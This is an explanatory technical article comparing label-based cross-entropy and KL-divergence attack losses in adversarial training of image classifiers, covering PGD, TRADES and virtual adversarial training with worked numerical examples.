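# The attack loss in adversarial training: divergence from the natural prediction or cross-entropy to the true label

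## Adversarial training and the two losses inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. At each training step, an attack alters the input slightly to push the classifier towards a mistake, and the classifier then learns from the altered input. The attack tries to maximize a number called the attack loss. Researchers mostly use one of two attack losses, which measure how far the prediction is from either the correct label or the classifier's own prediction for the unaltered input.

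### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for tiny changes that would make a neural network misclassify images it had classified correctly, and found them for every image they tried. A person could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with different settings or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

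Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they behave linearly enough to share a weakness of linear models. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that raises the output increases the output by εmn. This increase grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε, and an image has thousands of inputs. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation per image, so it was fast enough to run throughout training. One of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the examples this attack produced. After adversarial training, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%.

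An attack needs a limit, because a large enough change destroys the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may move each one by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. The usual limit is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which is the set of images whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε = 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The limit does not restrict how many values may change, so the attack may alter all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

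### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

For each class i, a classifier computes a score $z_i$, its logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy to the true label y is $-\log p_y$. It depends only on $p_y$, the predicted probability of the correct class. It is zero when $p_y$ is 1 and grows without bound as $p_y$ falls towards 0.

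The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole sets of probabilities, p and q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree on every class and positive otherwise.

Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for bird. These probabilities are the natural prediction. A perturbation changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Cross-entropy to the label "cat" rises from 0.36 to 0.92, and the KL divergence from the natural prediction to the perturbed one rises from zero to 0.21. The divergence doesn't depend on the label, so it would still be 0.21 if the true label were "dog", but cross-entropy to the label would fall from 1.61 to 0.69.

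Cross-entropy to the label is a special case of KL divergence. If p is the label written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else, the KL formula reduces to $-\log q_y$, which is the cross-entropy.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work starts from:

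$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, θ the network's weights and $f_\theta(x)$ its vector of probabilities. L is cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the limit can cause, and the outer minimization looks for weights that keep this loss low. If training could make the inner maximum small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image would fool the network.

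Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks as δ varies, and Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that finding the highest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. But Mądry and colleagues searched from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, so the method can use any peak about equally well. They acknowledged that some isolated, much higher peak might exist, and conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find it.

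A second approximation bears more directly on the choice of attack loss. An attacker wants to cause a misclassification, but classification error has no useful gradient, so the attack maximises cross-entropy instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a construction, shown here with ten classes, in which this fails. One perturbation leaves a probability of 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one other and 0.10 on each of the rest. The classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another perturbation leaves 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a wrong one, so the classifier is wrong, but cross-entropy is 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the error. Cross-entropy is therefore not automatically the right attack loss, although KL divergence is a proxy too.

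The usual search method is projected gradient descent with k steps, or PGD-k. (The name is standard, although the search climbs.)

1. Start from the clean image plus a small random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every pixel value. Keep only its sign, and move each value by a fixed step α in that direction.
3. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
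4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken k steps.

In symbols, with A for the attack loss and Π for the projection:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} A(\delta_t))\big)$$

Taking the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ limit because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so there is no reason to change a value less when its gradient is weak. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two colour levels each, at a limit of eight levels. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

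Once the search ends, training treats the perturbation as a constant and updates the weights on the perturbed image as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this step. It shows that, under certain conditions, the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the perturbation that maximises the loss, gives a valid direction for reducing that maximum loss. Networks do not meet those conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

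### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacks that measure them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered the images to try to change its answers, and the figure means little unless the attack is specified. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, the same attack with 20 steps. A stronger attack might fool the network on more images, so each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on the network's true robustness.

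PGD-20, usually maximizing cross-entropy to the label, became a common test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a harder test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published networks, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

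*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking as a state in which a network's gradients do not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail to find examples that do exist, and so overestimate robust accuracy.

The error can be large. One network in the study by Croce and Hein kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% against AutoAttack. Cross-entropy is prone to this error because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability on the correct class approaches 1, and a computer may then round it to exactly zero. Dividing all the logits of another network in the study by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though this doesn't change how the network classifies any input.

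### The attack loss and the training loss

Adversarial training uses a loss in two places. The search for a perturbation maximises the attack loss, and the weight update then minimises the training loss. In the min-max objective they are the same function, but the procedure also works with two different ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Adversarial Training*, write the general algorithm with a separate loss for each place and allow a separate label for each as well.

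Standard adversarial training, introduced by Mądry and colleagues, uses cross-entropy to the label for both losses. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main alternative, TRADES, which is derived from a bound on the error under attack. The TRADES training loss has one term for classifying clean images correctly and another for keeping the predictions on clean and perturbed images close.

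| Recipe | Attack loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Cross-entropy between the perturbed prediction and the true label | The same cross-entropy |
| TRADES | KL divergence from the natural prediction to the perturbed one | Cross-entropy between the natural prediction and the true label, plus β times the KL divergence |

The weight β sets how much clean accuracy training may give up for robustness. The original paper writes it as 1/λ, and a common value on CIFAR-10 is 6, which *SORA* (2026) still uses, together with ten PGD steps on the KL term. Papers differ in the order of the two predictions inside the divergence, which matters a little. In the cat example, swapping them changes the value from 0.21 to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

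A label attack maximises cross-entropy to the label, and a divergence attack maximises the KL divergence from the natural prediction. The table pairs each attack with its original training loss, but other pairings exist. Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method, ran a label attack and then penalised the distance between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 1,440 training configurations, used the same label attack for standard adversarial training and TRADES to make them easier to compare.

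Two papers that both report results for "TRADES" may therefore have trained on different adversarial examples. Comparing the two recipes in their original forms changes both the attack loss and the training loss, so a difference in accuracy is not by itself evidence for or against either attack. When a label attack generates the examples for the KL term of TRADES, the argument from Danskin's theorem also no longer applies, because the attack does not search for the worst case of the quantity that training reduces.

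The divergence attack is older than TRADES. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) already sought the perturbation that moved a model's prediction furthest, in KL divergence, from its prediction on the clean input. The aim there was to make predictions smoother around each data point, and because the attack needs no label, it also works on unlabelled data. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, set the two attacks side by side in what is essentially one formula:

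$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big[\,t,\; f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

D measures the gap between two sets of probabilities, and t is the attack target, which the search pushes the prediction away from. The attack is a label attack if t is the one-hot label, and a divergence attack if t is the network's current prediction on the clean image.

With ε and the number of steps fixed, an attack can move the model's output away from the true label or away from the model's own natural prediction. Researchers have not settled on which gives better training examples. The label stays the same throughout training and, barring errors in the data, is right even where the network is wrong. The natural prediction carries information about every class, but it changes with each weight update and includes the network's current mistakes. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher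 Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) maximises an equally weighted sum of the two losses, using the label term to push towards an error and the KL term to disturb the rest of the distribution.

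## How each attack generates an example, step by step

The label attack and the divergence attack run the same PGD loop with different attack targets. The target affects the loop only through the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the logits. This gradient determines how much weight the search gives each class's logit and, for the divergence attack, also limits where the search can start.

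### The label attack

Let q be the prediction on the perturbed image, z the logits behind it, and $e_y$ the true label as a one-hot vector. Because $\log q_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, cross-entropy to the label is

$$-\log q_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to a single logit $z_k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $q_k$. Together:

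$$\nabla_z \left(-\log q_y\right) = q - e_y$$

For the cat picture, with probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for bird, this gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The attack lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. The gradient's dog component is twice its bird component because the network gives dog twice the probability.

PGD changes pixels, so it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels rather than the logits. By the chain rule, this gradient is $J^\top(q - e_y)$. The Jacobian $J$ has one row per class and one column per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that class's logit changes with that pixel value. Backpropagation computes the product without constructing $J$.

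To illustrate one step, suppose an image has only two pixel values. Raising the first by one colour level lowers the cat logit by 0.1 and raises the dog logit by 0.1. Raising the second by one level raises the cat logit by 0.1 and lowers the bird logit by 0.1. Each value can change by at most eight levels in total, and each step changes it by two, as in the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues.

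1. Draw a random starting point within the limit, say offsets of −3 and −7 levels. The prediction there is 0.57, 0.18 and 0.25, and cross-entropy to "cat" is 0.56.
2. Subtract the one-hot label from the prediction, which gives (−0.43, 0.18, 0.25).
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobian. The gradient is about 0.06 for the first pixel value and −0.07 for the second.
4. Keep the signs and move two levels each way, to −1 and −9.
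5. Project. The offset of −9 is outside the limit, so it becomes −8. The prediction is now 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30, and cross-entropy has risen to 0.77.

After six more steps the offsets are +8 and −8, the cat probability is 0.17, and the network answers "dog" with probability 0.55.

The label attack does not need the random start. Its gradient at the clean image is $J^\top(p - e_y)$, where p is the natural prediction, which is normally not zero unless the network puts all its probability on the label. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the label attack as a search that starts at the clean image. In training, the random start adds variety. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per batch, since each image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up.

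### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues arrived at the divergence attack from a different direction, by asking what the error under attack consists of. Their theory covers two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, the network outputs one score f(x), and the sign of the score is the predicted class, so the network is right when f(x)y is positive. They work with three error rates:

- The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the network gets wrong with no attack.
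- The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where f is zero.
- The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share for which at least one permitted perturbation, including no change at all, gives a wrong answer.

An image that counts towards the robust error is either wrong already or right but too close to the boundary. It cannot be both, so the rates add up exactly:

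$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, divided into intervals of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that matches these labels has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a border. A classifier that always answers "+1" is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can increase its error.

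A surrogate loss φ, which is large when its argument is negative, then replaces the error rates. The theory requires φ to be classification-calibrated, meaning that a score with the wrong sign always has a strictly higher average loss than the best available score, except where both classes are equally likely. The hinge loss max(1 − α, 0) and the logistic loss both meet this condition.

Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper then holds for any non-negative calibrated φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, any distribution of images and labels, and any λ > 0:

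$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)\right]$$

Here $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach, $R_\phi(f)$ is the average of φ(f(X)Y) on clean images, and $R^*_\phi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error, and is the identity for the hinge loss. B(X, ε) is the set of permitted inputs around X. The robust error exceeds the best possible natural error by at most the sum of an accuracy term, which depends on how well the network classifies clean images, and a robustness term, which depends on how far a perturbation can push the score toward the opposite sign from its value on the clean image.

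The label Y appears in the accuracy term and nowhere else. It leaves the robustness term in one line of the proof. The boundary error is the probability that X lies near the boundary and that f(X)Y > 0. Zhang and colleagues drop the condition f(X)Y > 0, which can only make the probability larger:

$$\Pr[X \text{ near the boundary},\, f(X)Y > 0] \;\le\; \Pr[X \text{ near the boundary}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)\right]$$

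Without the condition, we only need to know whether a perturbation can change the network's answer, which doesn't depend on the true label. But an image that the network misclassifies close to the boundary is now counted in both terms, so this step of the proof gives a looser bound for a network that makes many such mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no tighter bound of this form exists for losses φ that fall to zero as their argument grows. They also measured both sides of the bound on a two-class problem, telling handwritten ones from threes, with λ between 2 and 5. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. But the robust error in those runs was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it bounded. Because the task is easy and produces almost no errors, these measurements are little evidence of how tight the bound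 is on CIFAR-10.

Standard adversarial training also minimises the worst case of φ(f(X')Y), which is an upper bound on the robust error. Zhang and colleagues object that this bound may be loose on complex problems and that it does not capture the trade-off between natural and robust error.

### From two classes to many

Theorem 3.1 does not cover ten classes. Zhang and colleagues extend the method by what they call a heuristic. They leave out $\psi^{-1}$, replace φ with a loss 𝓛 that suits several classes, such as cross-entropy, and move λ out of the loss to serve as a weight:

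$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), f_\theta(X')\big)\right]$$

From here on, $f_\theta$ is again a vector of probabilities. In the notes to the official TRADES code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues insist that the loss in the robustness term should be classification-calibrated, and they use this requirement to distinguish TRADES from adversarial logit pairing, which uses a squared distance.

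The extension from two classes to many changes the attack. In the two-class theorem, the robustness term grows only when f(X') moves against the sign of f(X). Its gradient at the clean image is nonzero unless f(X) is zero, and it points away from the predicted class, so the search behaves like a label attack that uses the predicted class as the label. The multi-class loss compares the full probability vectors for X and X', which are equal when X' is the clean image. The attack loss therefore starts at its minimum and rises with any change in the prediction, including one that makes the network more certain of the class it already predicts, which would lower the two-class term.

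### The gradient of the divergence attack

During the search, the natural prediction p stays fixed and only q moves. The KL divergence splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The first sum is minus the entropy of p, which does not depend on the perturbation because it contains no q. The rest of the formula is cross-entropy to p, with p taking the place of a label. Cross-entropy to p and KL divergence from p therefore differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient and maximiser. In the cat example, the entropy of p is 0.80. When the prediction moves to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, cross-entropy to p rises from 0.80 to 1.01 and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.21.

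This explains why *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) can write the robustness term of TRADES as a cross-entropy between two predictions, where most papers write a KL divergence. The choice doesn't affect the attack as long as p is the target. It can affect the weight update, because the entropy of p depends on the weights, so training can also lower the cross-entropy by making p more confident.

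To get the logit gradient, substitute $\log q_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ again. The probabilities in p add up to one, so cross-entropy to p becomes

$$-\sum_i p_i z_i + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $-p_k + q_k$, and so

$$\nabla_z \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = q - p$$

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression and shows that the gradient with respect to the clean image's logits has a quite different form. That gradient is used in the weight update but not in the attack. *Adaptive Regularization of Labels* (2019) gives the same "prediction minus target" rule for soft labels in general, up to a scaling constant.

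The only difference from the label attack is that p replaces $e_y$. When the probabilities for the cat picture are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the label attack's logit gradient is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and the divergence attack's is (−0.3, 0.3, 0). The label attack still pushes the bird logit up, while the divergence attack does not yet push it either way because the probability of bird has not changed from the natural prediction.

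### Why the search starts from noise

At the clean image, $q$ equals $p$, so the logit gradient $q - p$ is zero, and the input gradient $J^\top(q - p)$ is zero for any network. PGD steps along the sign of the input gradient, which is also zero, so if it started from the clean image it would stay there for all $k$ steps.

Zhang and colleagues point this out and start the search slightly to one side. Their Algorithm 1 treats each training image as follows:

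1. Add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Run K steps of PGD from there, with 𝓛(f(x), f(x')) as the attack loss, where x' is the perturbed image.
3. Update the weights to reduce the TRADES training loss.

For CIFAR-10 they used a limit of 0.031, a step of 0.007 and K = 10. The noise is much smaller than the limit, about a quarter of one colour level, whereas Mądry and colleagues start anywhere within the limit. The gradient after such a small displacement is small, but the attack uses only its sign, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full 0.007 at the first step. Five steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit.

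Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, implements the same procedure in about twenty lines. Its function accepts labels to match the library's other attacks but doesn't use them. Some variants of the divergence attack do use the label. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) moves the image by the gradient of the KL loss and uses the label only to decide when to stop. It checks the label before each step and ends the search a set number of steps after the network first gets the image wrong.

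### The first steps of the divergence attack

Near the clean image, a second-order expansion describes the attack loss well. Let u = Jδ be the change in the logits that a small perturbation δ causes. Writing out both predictions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j + u_j} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_i p_i u_i$$

where z now stands for the clean logits. To first order, the difference between the two logarithms is $\sum_i p_i u_i$, which the last term cancels. This is the zero gradient again. The second-order part remains:

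$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J\, \delta$$

Here diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix between the two δs, $F = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives the same expansion differently, by expanding the log-probabilities of each class. According to *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021), the expansion's error grows with the cube of the perturbation's length. The network's curvature doesn't appear in the second-order term because it would be multiplied by a gradient that is zero at the unperturbed input, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains for language models.

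The expression $u^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)u$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its natural probability. Adding the same amount to every logit produces no variance and leaves the prediction unchanged. The divergence is largest when a perturbation changes the logits of probable classes by very different amounts. When the network is confident, logit changes produce little variance. With two classes, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one class has probability 0.99.

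Near the clean image, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation, so a perturbation ten times smaller produces a divergence about a hundred times smaller, whereas the label attack's loss changes in proportion to the perturbation. The gradient of the divergence is approximately Fδ, so the first step depends on the random starting noise. Multiplying the noise by F stretches it most along the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive and removes the parts that leave the prediction unchanged. With ten classes, F has rank at most nine, so the first gradient, before PGD takes its sign, lies in a space of at most nine dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

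The expansion also gives δ and −δ the same value, a symmetry the label attack lacks. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) describes this geometrically. The most sensitive eigenvector of F defines a line but not which way to move along it. In the two-pixel toy, noise of +0.2 and −0.3 levels leads to a first step that lowers the cat probability from 0.70 to 0.54. Reversing the signs of the noise reverses the step, which then raises the probability to 0.82. Because the toy's logits are linear in the pixels, the search continues in that direction to the limit and ends with a cat probability of 0.96.

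Because of terms beyond the second order, lowering the network's confidence increases the divergence slightly more than raising it does. With two classes and a natural probability of 0.9, moving the logit difference down by one unit gives a divergence of 0.059, and moving it up by one unit gives 0.035. At a tenth of a unit, the two values are 0.00046 and 0.00044. The difference is therefore very small at the scale of the starting noise, where the search's initial direction is set. A real network is not linear, and its gradients may reverse the search in later steps, but the KL loss itself does not rule out the unhelpful direction of raising confidence.

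*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* uses the expansion directly. If the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best δ under the expansion is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image, F has 3,072 rows and columns, so storing and decomposing it takes a lot of memory and computation. The method instead recovers the eigenvector from a 10 × 10 matrix, with one row and column per class, and uses it as the perturbation. This shortcut doesn't work for the ℓ∞ limit, because the point that maximizes a quadratic form over a cube is generally not an eigenvector.

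### Which way round the divergence goes

The divergence is usually KL(p‖q), from the natural prediction p to the perturbed prediction q. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) explicitly define it this way in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, and *SORA* does the same. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) also uses this order and writes the label loss as KL(y‖q), so the two losses differ only in their target, p or y. Other papers reverse the order. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes KL(q‖p), and the early-stopping attack also puts the perturbed prediction first.

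Some of this may come from the argument order of PyTorch's KL function, which takes the logarithm of the perturbed prediction q first and the natural prediction p second, but returns KL(p‖q). The Torchattacks code therefore lists the perturbed prediction first, and a reader who copies that order into a formula ends up with the reverse, KL(q‖p).

The order makes no difference to the expansion. *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) shows that the quadratic approximation still holds after the swap, so both versions have a zero gradient at the clean image and nearly the same first steps. They separate as the perturbation grows. The logit gradient of the reversed divergence is

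$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_k} = q_k \left(\log \frac{q_k}{p_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right)$$

KL(q‖p) also cannot exceed minus the logarithm of the smallest probability in p. In the cat example this limit is 2.30, and the search would reach it by moving all the probability to bird, the class the network considered least likely. KL(p‖q) rises without bound as the probability in q of any class with positive natural probability approaches zero. For a given proportional fall, it rises most for cat, the class with the highest natural probability. Lowering the probability of the predicted class is closer to what a label attack does to an image that the network gets right, so the usual order, KL(p‖q), also matches an attacker's aim better.

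### Virtual adversarial training and unlabelled images

Before TRADES, Miyato and colleagues described the zero-gradient problem in full in their work on virtual adversarial training. The fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues relies on a linear approximation of the loss at the clean image, but for the divergence, that approximation is zero everywhere.

Their solution uses the second-order term on purpose. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the perturbation they want is the top eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, which they call H and which equals F when the loss is KL divergence. They find it by power iteration, a standard method that multiplies a random vector by the matrix again and again. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the top eigenvector, so the direction converges to it unless the random vector happened to be exactly perpendicular. H itself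 is too large to compute, but the gradient at the clean image is zero, so a single gradient nearby is enough to estimate the product:

$$H d \approx \frac{1}{\xi} \, \nabla_r\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x + r)\big)\Big|_{r = \xi d}$$

Here d is a random vector of length one and ξ is 0.000001. The attack computes this gradient, rescales it to length ε, and uses it as the perturbation.

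The first step of the TRADES attack is almost the same calculation. It adds a little noise, computes one gradient, and moves the input. But TRADES uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, and it then takes nine more steps from points where the perturbation is no longer small and the expansion is no longer accurate. Miyato and colleagues stop after one iteration because they found no substantial improvement from more. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary test images rather than resistance to an attacker, so they had less need to find the worst-case perturbation.

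The direction does matter for that aim. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with no such training had a test error of 1.11%. Training on random perturbations of fixed length lowered it to 0.84%, and training on virtual adversarial perturbations lowered it to 0.64%. Training on one-step label attacks gave 0.79% under an ℓ∞ limit and 0.71% under a Euclidean limit. The gap between 0.71% and 0.64% is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, and the training loss changed along with the attack, so these figures are weak evidence that the divergence attack generates better examples.

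The divergence attack has a clearer advantage on unlabelled images, because it uses the network's current prediction in place of the missing label. Miyato and colleagues call the attack "virtual" for this reason. They illustrate its effect with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through clusters of points that belonged together. The divergence was large for points near the boundary, and reducing it moved the boundary into the empty space between clusters.

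When labels were scarce, virtual adversarial perturbations gave much lower test error on real images than random perturbations did. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, the errors were 1.36% and 6.81% respectively. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, they were 14.87% and 18.56%. An attack that uses the true label could not have used the unlabelled images without first assigning labels to them. Zhang and colleagues note that more unlabelled images would also give TRADES a better estimate of its robustness term.

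The accuracy of the natural prediction depends on the network that makes it. Miyato and colleagues use this prediction in place of the true distribution, arguing that the two should be close when there are many labelled examples, but unlabelled data help most when there are few. For unlabelled images, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* avoids relying on the natural prediction of the network being trained. Its KL term compares the perturbed prediction with that of a separate network, which is trained beforehand in the ordinary way and then kept fixed.

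## When the two attacks choose different perturbations

The label attack's logit gradient is q − e_y and the divergence attack's is q − p, so they differ by a vector that stays fixed during the search:

$$q - e_y = (q - p) + (p - e_y)$$

The vector p − e_y is the network's error on the clean image. It is short when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, and the two attacks then push the logits in nearly the same direction. If the network is wrong or unsure, the vector is long and the attacks can produce opposite perturbations. In the examples below, the classes are cat, dog and bird, in that order, and the image always shows a cat.

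### A confident, correct input

Suppose the natural prediction is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the search has reached a perturbed prediction of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The label attack's logit gradient is (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) and the divergence attack's is (−0.30, 0.22, 0.08). Both gradients lower the cat logit and raise the other two, and the angle between them is about one degree. PGD's next step will therefore be almost the same under either attack, although the divergence attack's first step depends on its starting noise.

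### A misclassified input

Now let the natural prediction be (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), so the network predicts "dog". Suppose perturbations within the limit can produce two predictions, u = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and v = (0.15, 0.75, 0.10). In practice many more are possible, and PGD may not find the one with the highest loss, but two are enough to compare how the losses rank them.

Cross-entropy to "cat" is 0.511 for u and 1.897 for v. The label attack therefore picks v, which makes the network more certain of its wrong answer. The divergences are

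$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u) = 0.3 \log \tfrac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.6 \log \tfrac{0.6}{0.3} = 0.208$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, v) = 0.3 \log \tfrac{0.3}{0.15} + 0.6 \log \tfrac{0.6}{0.75} = 0.074$$

The bird terms are zero because the bird probability does not change. The divergence attack picks u, which corrects the network's mistake by changing its prediction to "cat". Cross-entropy to "cat" falls from its clean value of 1.204, so the perturbed image is easier to classify than the original.

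The prediction u is the same as the perturbed prediction in the confident example. The label gradient does not depend on the natural prediction, so it is still (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10). But the divergence gradient has changed from (−0.30, 0.22, 0.08) to (0.30, −0.30, 0), so the divergence attack now raises the cat logit.

TRADES then trains on u with its KL term, which moves the perturbed prediction back towards "dog" and the clean prediction towards "cat". The clean cross-entropy term also pushes the clean prediction towards "cat". Only part of the weight update therefore reinforces the network's mistake.

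### An uncertain, correct input

The divergence attack can also miss a reachable error. Suppose the natural prediction is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), so the network narrowly predicts "cat", and the reachable predictions are r = (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) and s = (0.55, 0.20, 0.25).

The label attack picks r, where cross-entropy is 1.050, compared with 0.598 for s. The network predicts "dog" for r, so the attack succeeds. The divergence attack picks s, where the divergence is 0.237, compared with 0.049 for r. The network still predicts "cat" for s, with slightly higher probability than without the perturbation.

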